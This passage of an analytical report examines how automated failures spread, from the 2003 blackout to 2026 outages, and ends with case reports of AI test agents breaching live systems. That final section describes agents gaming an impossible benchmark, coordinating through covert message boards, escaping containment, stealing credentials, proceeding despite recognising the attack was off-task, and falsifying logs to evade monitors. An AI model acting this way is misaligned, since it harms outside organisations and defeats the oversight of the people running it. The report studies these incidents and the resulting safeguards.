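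The most likely explanation is that more and larger data centres are now in the same area and react in similar ways. NERC expects the losses to keep growing as sites become larger and more clustered, according to Savalia. But three large events in one region are a small sample, and companies may have become better at noticing and reporting smaller ones since 2024. These losses are also not blackouts, and nobody has used them to show that more people now lose power or lose it for longer.

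Duration may be a bigger worry for cyberattacks. Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER Magazine that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. His company sells security services and he gives no data on recovery times, so this is an informed opinion from an interested party. If he is right, faster recovery would make disasters smaller even if it prevented no attacks.

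### When people lose the skill to take over

In July 2026, people were an important fallback. PJM's staff reduced generation within minutes, and Dominion's staff helped lower the voltage. They could do this because they do such work regularly. If AI took over the routine adjustments, staff would have less practice for when the AI failed.

A 2025 study of endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) in Poland found that after they began using AI, they detected growths in a smaller share of patients when working without it than they had before. Their equipment and training were the same, which suggests that they had come to rely on the AI to draw their attention to growths.

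An invented example shows how such a loss affects the size of a failure. Suppose doctors find growths in 30 of every 100 patients without AI and in 36 with it, but after a year of using AI, they find growths in only 25 when they work alone.

| | Found with AI | Found without AI | Lost if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36 | 30 | 6, or 17% |
| A year later | 36 | 25 | 11, or 31% |

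Dependence has almost doubled, although the AI is no better than before. Patients still benefit whenever it works, and average results over a year could improve even with a few outages. The danger is an outage that affects many hospitals at once, because each would have a weaker fallback than before it bought the system.

The Polish study compared an earlier period with a later one, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. A comparison with similar doctors who never used AI would better account for these differences. It is also unclear whether the skill would return after a few weeks of unaided work. If it did, hospitals could preserve doctors' ability to work without AI at little expense by scheduling regular sessions without it.

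The result may not transfer to a control room either. Lost practice could do more harm there, because an operator whose AI controller fails may have to take over a task in the middle of an emergency, whereas an endoscopist working without AI still does the whole examination. But grid operators can rehearse rare emergencies on simulators, which would slow the loss of skill. A utility could test whether skills decline by measuring how quickly its staff handle a simulated fault before and after it introduces AI, and comparing them with a group that continues to work by hand.

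### Comparing similar systems

These data seldom compare systems that differ only in how integrated they are. Virginia's data centres grew, clustered together and adopted similar controls during the same years, so the records cannot show how much each change contributed. Similarly, if a utility that relies heavily on AI is also larger and has newer equipment than one that does not, comparing the two will not isolate the effect of AI.

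The 2024 event comes closest to a fair comparison, because data centres with different backup systems experienced the same six dips. Those with the counting control tended to stay disconnected for hours, while those with ordinary battery systems could reconnect quickly. But we cannot calculate how much the counting control raised the chance of disconnecting, because NERC reported only the demand that disconnected, not how much nearby data-centre demand stayed connected.

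The recorders that NERC wants at data centres could supply the missing figures. The new rules may also help, because Texas required ride-through before PJM did, so the two regions can be compared. If similar faults now disconnect a smaller share of data-centre demand in Texas than they did before August 2026, and the share in Virginia has not changed, that would be good evidence that the settings matter more than the number of data centres.

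## Case reports of large software and network failures

Investigators can trace a single failure from its first fault to its end even when there are no similar systems to compare fairly. Official inquiries and company reports record how the failure spread, how long it took and what stopped it. The five cases below date from 2003 to 2026. Investigators have not found that AI caused any of them, but in each case software acted automatically across many connected systems.

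### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout traced it to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines disconnected after touching trees that the company had let grow too tall. Neighbouring companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but without alarms the operators did not understand how serious it was.

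The remaining lines took over the load until 4:06, when another major line overloaded and disconnected. The failure then spread through eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes, as automatic equipment shut down lines and power stations. Customers lost 61,800 megawatts of supply, some for up to four days. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell, two public health researchers, later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

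The cascade ended when the grid broke into separate islands. Some islands kept their power because they happened to have enough generation to meet their demand, and strong lines farther away absorbed the surges. AI had no part in the blackout. The alarm system was conventional software, and engineers later found a programming error in it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Shortly after 2:30 p.m., with the market already falling, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint inquiry by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another.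 Their trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

Traders who profit from price differences between futures and shares carried the fall into the stock market. The futures fell 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. As prices became erratic, many firms' programs stopped trading, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier.

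An automatic five-second trading pause stopped the fall in futures. Much of the loss was temporary, because most share prices had recovered by 3 p.m. and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The inquiry described programs that followed preset rules, and it did not attribute the crash to AI. Its explanation may be incomplete, because a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

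### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a small file to help their computers recognise new attacks. According to the company's root cause analysis, the file made a program check 21 pieces of information when it had received only 20. The program ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, so its error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed machines belonged to hospitals, banks and airlines. Parametrix, a firm that models cloud risk for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

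Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not repair the affected computers, many of which technicians had to fix by hand. The disruption lasted longer at some companies than at others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but an ordinary programming error caused the crash.

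### The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025

Many companies run their websites and apps on computers rented from Amazon Web Services. Its data centres in northern Virginia host a database called DynamoDB, which other Amazon services also use. Several copies of a program keep the database's internet addresses up to date. Amazon's account of the failure describes a rare error of timing between two of them:

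1. One copy fell behind while applying an old set of addresses.
2. Another copy applied a newer set and began to delete sets that were out of date.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new addresses with its old ones.
4. The faster copy deleted that old set, which was now in use, and the database had no address at all.

Programs could no longer find the database, although its computers still worked. Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but by then the service that starts new virtual computers had lost contact with many of its physical machines. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and the attempts expired before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and full recovery took about 14 hours.

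Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received more than 17 million from users around the world. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Amazon's account does not mention AI as a cause. The program that deleted the addresses was conventional automation, but it could remove a major service from the internet without a person's approval.

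### The disruptions of November 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft changed the software on the gateway servers that connect users to its Exchange Online e-mail service. The change contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that three ordinary conditions exposed the defect on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. None of these would have caused an outage without the defect.

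As servers failed, Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to others, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, and a separate fault prevented the barriers between groups of servers from containing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Roughly 14% of the servers had been lost before the outage. If users' requests stayed constant, that loss would give each remaining server about 16% more work, and a loss of 80% would give each one five times its normal work.

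Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems during the Microsoft outage, according to Downdetector figures in CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and some staff turned to paper records. It also cites an outside estimate that the outage cost about $7 billion in total. Microsoft found no business messages that had been permanently lost.

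Engineers ended the outage by taking servers out of service, restarting them, installing a fix and restarting them again. They had to restore traffic gradually because waiting requests overwhelmed servers that went back into service too soon.

On 13 November, a technician installed a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a faulty fibre-optic line had kept the router from configuring itself properly, but that the technician "ultimately forced it through". A flood of messages then spread over a backup copper line and made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

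The FAA halted departures nationwide for about four hours, blocked traffic from El Dorado and a site in Texas, and switched off a suspect function on about 60 routers. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports that the outage led to more than 16,000 cancelled flights. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and that all landed safely.

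The cause is still disputed. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured the new one. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The findings are preliminary, and both Duffy's department and L3Harris have an interest in how responsibility is divided.

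Two smaller disruptions followed on 16 November. JPMorgan Chase attributed slow payments and online banking to a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that customers of other banks had trouble only when dealing with Chase.

United Airlines also delayed some departures because of a technology fault. Jagran Josh's *Apple, Microsoft, Banks and Airlines Hit By Tech Outages* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 90 minutes and affected about 945 flights, while Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026) reports about 30 minutes and fewer than 150 flights. Without a detailed account from United, neither set of figures is reliable.

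The evidence reported so far does not support speculation that AI caused these failures. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Chase described a software bug, and the reports on United do not suggest that AI was involved. The evidence is weakest for United and strongest for Microsoft, which has published a final report, although it is the company's own account and not an independent inquiry.

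### Cascades and common causes

The table compares the larger failures. The losses come from different methods, so they are not a ranking.

| Failure | Form | Time to spread | Reported loss | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Cascade | About 7 minutes, after two hours of mounting trouble | $4–10 billion in the US | The grid split into islands |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Cascade | Minutes | Mostly reversed the same day | A five-second trading pause |
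| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Common cause | 78 minutes | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs by hand |
| Amazon, 2025 | Common cause for customers, cascade inside Amazon | Hours | $38–581 million in insured losses | Repairs by hand and limits on new work |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Common cause and cascade | Under 2 hours | About $7 billion | A software repair and gradual restarts |
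| FAA, 2026 | Cascade | Ground stop 18 minutes after detection | More than 16,000 cancelled flights | A halt to departures and isolation of two sites |

The CrowdStrike failure is the clearest example of a common-cause failure, because the same faulty update crashed each computer independently. In the flash crash, by contrast, each program's selling changed the prices and volumes that the other programs responded to, so briefly interrupting this loop was enough to stop the crash.

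The Microsoft outage combined a common cause with a cascade. Every gateway server with the July change had the same defect, but each failed only when its load became too high, and failed servers pushed more load onto the rest. The servers could have carried the extra traffic without the defect, and the outage might have stayed smaller if the load had not been redistributed. In Perrow's terms, small faults and normal conditions combined in a way the designers had not foreseen.

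The failures also spread beyond the companies where they began. Amazon's customers could not start services that depended on its database, and grounded aircraft missed their later flights. Estimates of total cost include some of these effects.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and stops programs from reacting to one another. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and later limits on how far a share's price may move within a few minutes.

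These limits have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held, and the pauses may have made this worse by leaving traders without current prices for those shares. In March 2020, 15-minute halts stopped trading across the US stock market on four days. An industry working group concluded that the halts worked as intended, although nobody can observe how prices would have moved without them.

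China's experience shows how a poorly designed trading halt can increase selling. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who saw prices approach the second limit had a reason to sell before the market closed. China suspended the rule within a week.

The FAA's ground stop worked in a similar way, but it halted a physical system. It let aircraft already in the air land while the network was unreliable, but it also led to thousands of cancelled flights. The halt caused much of the financial loss, though it was also a precaution against a collision. Halts are therefore most useful where stopping is safe, which is not the case in a hospital that would have to stop treating patients for four hours while engineers repair a computer.

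### Manual operation

Investigators of the 2003 blackout calculated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the 4:06 failure could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the supply that customers eventually lost. The operators had the authority to do this but lacked the information they needed, and once the fast cascade began, they had no time to intervene.

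After the 2003 blackout, Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory. In September 2011, the loss of a single line still led within 11 minutes to a blackout that affected 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico. The official inquiry found that operators had again lacked a full view of neighbouring networks. The 2011 blackout was much smaller than the one in 2003, but two events are too few to show whether the standards limited its size.

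Manual work can also be the slowest part of a recovery. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, but customers took days to repair every computer. Paper records kept some British hospital services going during the Microsoft outage, but they replaced only part of what staff had lost, and hospitals still cancelled operations.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to all its customers at once. Because the file crashed computers almost immediately, a staged release would probably have limited the damage. If the company had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and watched them for an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

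Microsoft had already used this safeguard, a staged release, in July 2026. The faulty change went out gradually over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without a visible problem, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A staged release catches a fault only if the fault's trigger occurs during the rollout. Microsoft's load tests also missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines than the ones most likely to fail. Recovery took longer because engineers' usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier.

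The FAA outage shows that a gradual rollout does not always limit the size of a failure. L3Harris planned to install 3,648 new routers. It had installed 400, of which 69 were in operation, according to CNN's *Investigators ‘very close’ to finding cause of nationwide ground stop*. Fewer than 2% of the planned routers were in use when one installation disrupted most of the FAA's high-altitude control centres. A gradual rollout limits a common-cause failure because fewer machines contain the flaw, but a cascade can still spread if one machine can flood the whole network.

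After a router outage in November 2009, the FAA introduced procedures for changing its network safely. Bedford told Congress that he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. He was also surprised that a router at such a remote site could have such a wide effect, which suggests that the FAA did not know how far a failure of its own equipment could spread.

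Releasing changes in stages also delays good ones. In a separate incident at Microsoft, an urgent repair took five or six days to reach all its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. A Microsoft executive now wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour. That would shorten attacks, but it would leave little time to discover faults like the one in CrowdStrike's file, which was also meant to protect customers quickly.

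### Alternative suppliers and routes

The Microsoft outage allows an unusually fair comparison of services with and without a fallback, because all were exposed to the same failure on the same day. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to another gateway and recovered earlier than Exchange Online. But the fallback was incomplete, because calendars and other features inside those services still needed data from Exchange Online.

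The same kind of switch had contributed to the outage. About 15 hours before it began, a network problem caused Teams to move automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. This kept Teams working but used up spare capacity that Exchange Online would need later. This case and that of the Virginia data centres, which all switched to backup power, show that a fallback that protects one service can put more strain on a shared system.

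Alternative suppliers limited the other losses to different degrees. Windows computers with another company's security software did not crash in July 2024. In October 2025, Amazon's data centres in other regions kept running, which helped customers who had already arranged to use them. Some of Amazon's worldwide services still relied on Virginia, so customers using other regions could still be affected. In November 2026, customers of other banks could bank as usual unless their payment involved Chase.

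Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones and change how it redistributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The changes directly address the cascade, but they have not yet been tested by a comparable failure. A useful test would be to overload one zone deliberately and check whether the others keep working.

### Lessons for AI

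These failures became large without AI because ordinary software already had the authority to act quickly across many systems, and many customers shared a supplier. An AI system in the same position could fail in the same ways. For example, an AI trading agent could sell without regard to price, or an AI network manager could delete an address still in use.

Some of the remedies would therefore apply to AI with little change. After its 2025 outage, Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a traffic-balancing program could remove when its health checks fail. A company could similarly cap an AI agent's actions, as with the hourly switching limit on the grid controller in the earlier example. But such a cap could also prevent the agent from dealing with a real emergency.

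These cases are less comparable to an AI system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Crashed computers and grounded flights are obvious, so they provide little evidence about how quickly people would notice wrong answers or how far those errors would spread.

During the Microsoft outage, the company's Copilot assistant lost some features, and tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft accounts returned errors. Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep a shared record of what they knew. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help them analyse faults, which could shorten a future outage. But if the agents run on the services they are meant to diagnose, they could fail in the same outage.

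### The bias in choosing large failures

Every case here is a large failure in a highly connected system, so the link between connection and the size of a failure looks stronger than these cases can prove. A fair comparison would also include connected systems that stopped a fault early and separate systems that failed repeatedly without attracting attention.

Studying only large failures also makes safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose a company writes 200 faulty updates over several years, and staged release catches 190 of them while they affect only a few machines. The other ten include all the large failures. An investigator who studies only those ten will find that staged release failed every time, although it worked in 95% of cases.

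The November disruptions happened within days of one another, and online rumours predicted a planned worldwide attack. CityNews suggests that the failures may not form a real cluster. If notable outages happened independently at an average rate of two a month, at least four would fall within some six-day period in about one year out of seven. That rate is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that several outages can happen in one week without a common cause.

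Companies usually publish a detailed account of a failure only after it has become too large to ignore, which biases case reports toward large failures. Researchers could reduce this bias by selecting cases before they know the outcome. For example, they could follow every faulty update at several companies for a year and record how many machines each update reached and which safeguard stopped it. Companies already hold much of this information.

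## Case reports of AI agents on live networks in 2026

AI had no known role in the large failures of 2003 to 2026 described above. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into other organisations' live computer systems during security tests, which neither company had intended. The damage was small compared with a blackout or a nationwide halt to flights, but it happened on real networks, which the laboratory studies of spread only imitated.

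### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing took control of parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

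The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program using a specific flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI has tried has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software to all of them. Three hours after the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted there. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test eventually used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal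 research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The accounts differ slightly on the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce passing answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

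Once inside, the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging system. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions and accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

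Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected and that the company had checked its published software and found it clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services. The agents also entered a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at either company.

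### Warnings and detection

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The last action it recorded came about two and a half days after the agents first obtained confidential data. OpenAI did not find that the agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this after asking Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and hearing that Hugging Face had already done so.

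OpenAI had received earlier warnings, as its report acknowledges:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message asking other agents for help | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the internal server | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
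| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which they had controlled since late June | Staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response until after the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test |

The repair on 5 and 6 July erased the old message board and closed the route the agents had used to gain control. The agents were back on the internet within about two days of the server's return. Leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating, so they treated the problem as a flaw in one server.

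When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. A company that relies on AI for its defence may therefore need a fallback that no outside supplier can switch off or restrict.

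### What determined the size of the intrusion

The intrusion was possible because the agents could reach a server with an internet connection, even though OpenAI had blocked them from connecting directly. A list of each agent's direct connections would therefore have left out some of the systems it could reach.

Stored credentials gave the agents access. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and credentials from inside the company then gave access to further systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run commands, most of the intrusion depended on such credentials, and that the agents used familiar techniques.

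Communication among the agents turned one agent's discovery into an attack by hundreds. After that agent showed that it could extract files from Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Their similarity probably helped the attack spread. Nearly all of them ran the same model and many had equally hopeless tasks, so an idea that appealed to one was likely to appeal to the others.

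OpenAI's slow detection harmed OpenAI more than Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already expelled the agents by 13 July. On 19 July, after the first group of agents had been stopped, agents running a different model found key material that the first group had left in storage and used it to regain control of the internal server. They also gained access to other internal systems and may have exposed a few of them to internet traffic.

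### Anthropic's three breaches and the public wiki

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the security tests of its Claude models. It found that the models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

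Network access was the main cause of the breaches. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation, although each behaved differently after reaching real systems.

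Anthropic was even slower than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The earliest was in April and Anthropic found it by 24 July, at least 12 weeks later. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breach. The low rate of one in 23,500 is only partly reassuring, because a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several such events, and its victims may not notice them.

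OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Agents that have no private channel and run on separated computers can still communicate through a website they can all read and edit.

### Harm done and harm that was possible

The third column of the table is inference about what could have happened if the agents had used the same access for other purposes, or if nobody had stopped them.

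| Case | Reported harm | Possible harm (inference) | What mainly determined the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exposed code, credentials and five customer datasets | Altered models or software reaching many of its users | Stored credentials and communication |
| OpenAI's own systems | Compromised research servers, which staff had to rebuild | Theft by outsiders through the openings the agents made | Slow detection |
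| Anthropic's tests | Unauthorised access at three organisations | Theft or deletion of those organisations' data | Network access and slow detection |
| Public wiki | Unauthorised contact between agents | Strangers reading the messages or posting instructions | Communication |

The incident at Hugging Face could have done the most damage through altered software, because one change could have reached many users at once, as the CrowdStrike update did. The agents modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged or released the change. Reaching the public would have taken further steps, any of which might have failed.

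Luck seems to have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues therefore think some outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them all at any time if it had known what they were doing.

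The agents' aims also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part, another that avoided deleting or restarting servers, and a third that vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner. But such restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

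Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week after the attack, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried it out. If a government blamed the wrong country during such a week, the mistake could do more harm than the intrusion.

### A new kind of failure, or negligence

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted rules for pausing or vetoing work on shared systems. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. The investigators believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even given a long time. One of them called the incident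 "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects this account. He told Gulf News that OpenAI had trained the agents to do what they did, that its security was extremely lax, and that the agents communicated because "they were rewarded for communicating with each other". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the intrusion on negligence, not on a super-capable AI going rogue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports the charge of negligence, reporting that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

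OpenAI's findings support much of Misra's explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but training also occasionally rewarded them for improvising other channels. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them.

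Lax security is a less complete explanation. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, so installing every available patch would not have stopped them. But OpenAI could have kept the agents from sharing a server, and it restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken control of one.

These explanations are compatible: reward can explain why the agents cooperated, and weak security can explain why they got so far, even if companies had not prepared for this kind of failure. The explanations differ more in what they imply about limiting the next failure. If negligence was the main cause, ordinary separation and prompt attention to alerts should keep such failures small. If groups of agents can combine discoveries in ways that a single intruder cannot, a thousand agents together may get past a barrier that would stop each one alone.

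### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could repeat the test on a closed copy of the network and change one condition at a time.

| Change | Expected result if security and reward explain the intrusion | Expected result if group behaviour is a separate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared server and exposed credentials | The agents stay contained | Some agents find another way to communicate and get out |
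| Keep the message board, but use a model never rewarded for improvised contact | Few agents join | Many agents still join |
| Run the same number of agents without any message board | They get about as far | They get much less far |

The early July repair was an accidental, incomplete version of the first test. The agents soon found another route, which supports the view that they are hard to contain. However, OpenAI had left them a shared server. It had also trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for such a board.

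OpenAI reports that using its normal product instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests. This suggests the behaviour depends heavily on how a company sets up its agents. But a low rate per agent may not be enough in a large group. If 5% of 20,000 agents would misbehave, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that do, and a single agent started the main message board.

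Outsiders can't yet run these tests. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

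METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. That access would help far more than a longer list of incidents, because most incidents combine weak security with training that rewarded the wrong behavior.

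### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Its later changes address each of the connections that had mattered:

- **Network access:** OpenAI removed the shared software server from the research environment. It now bars high-risk tests from direct or indirect internet access and puts two independent layers of network controls around them.
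- **Credentials:** It had already stopped giving new tests a shared credential in early July. It is also limiting the damage that one compromised machine can do to the rest.
- **Communication:** It is training models to treat messages from unverified channels with more suspicion, and to avoid actions that harm outsiders.
- **Detection:** Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

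A delay of an hour would have been short enough in July, because the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its methods after learning what to look for.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It also paused some training and tightened security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

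The new monitoring depends on accurate records, and the two main reports on the intrusion disagree about whether the agents could falsify them. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI gave them, about 7%. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, and the two reports may refer to different logs. But the agents did make a record show one command while the computer ran another, and a monitor that read only that record would have missed the command that ran.

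## Expert judgement and scenario estimates

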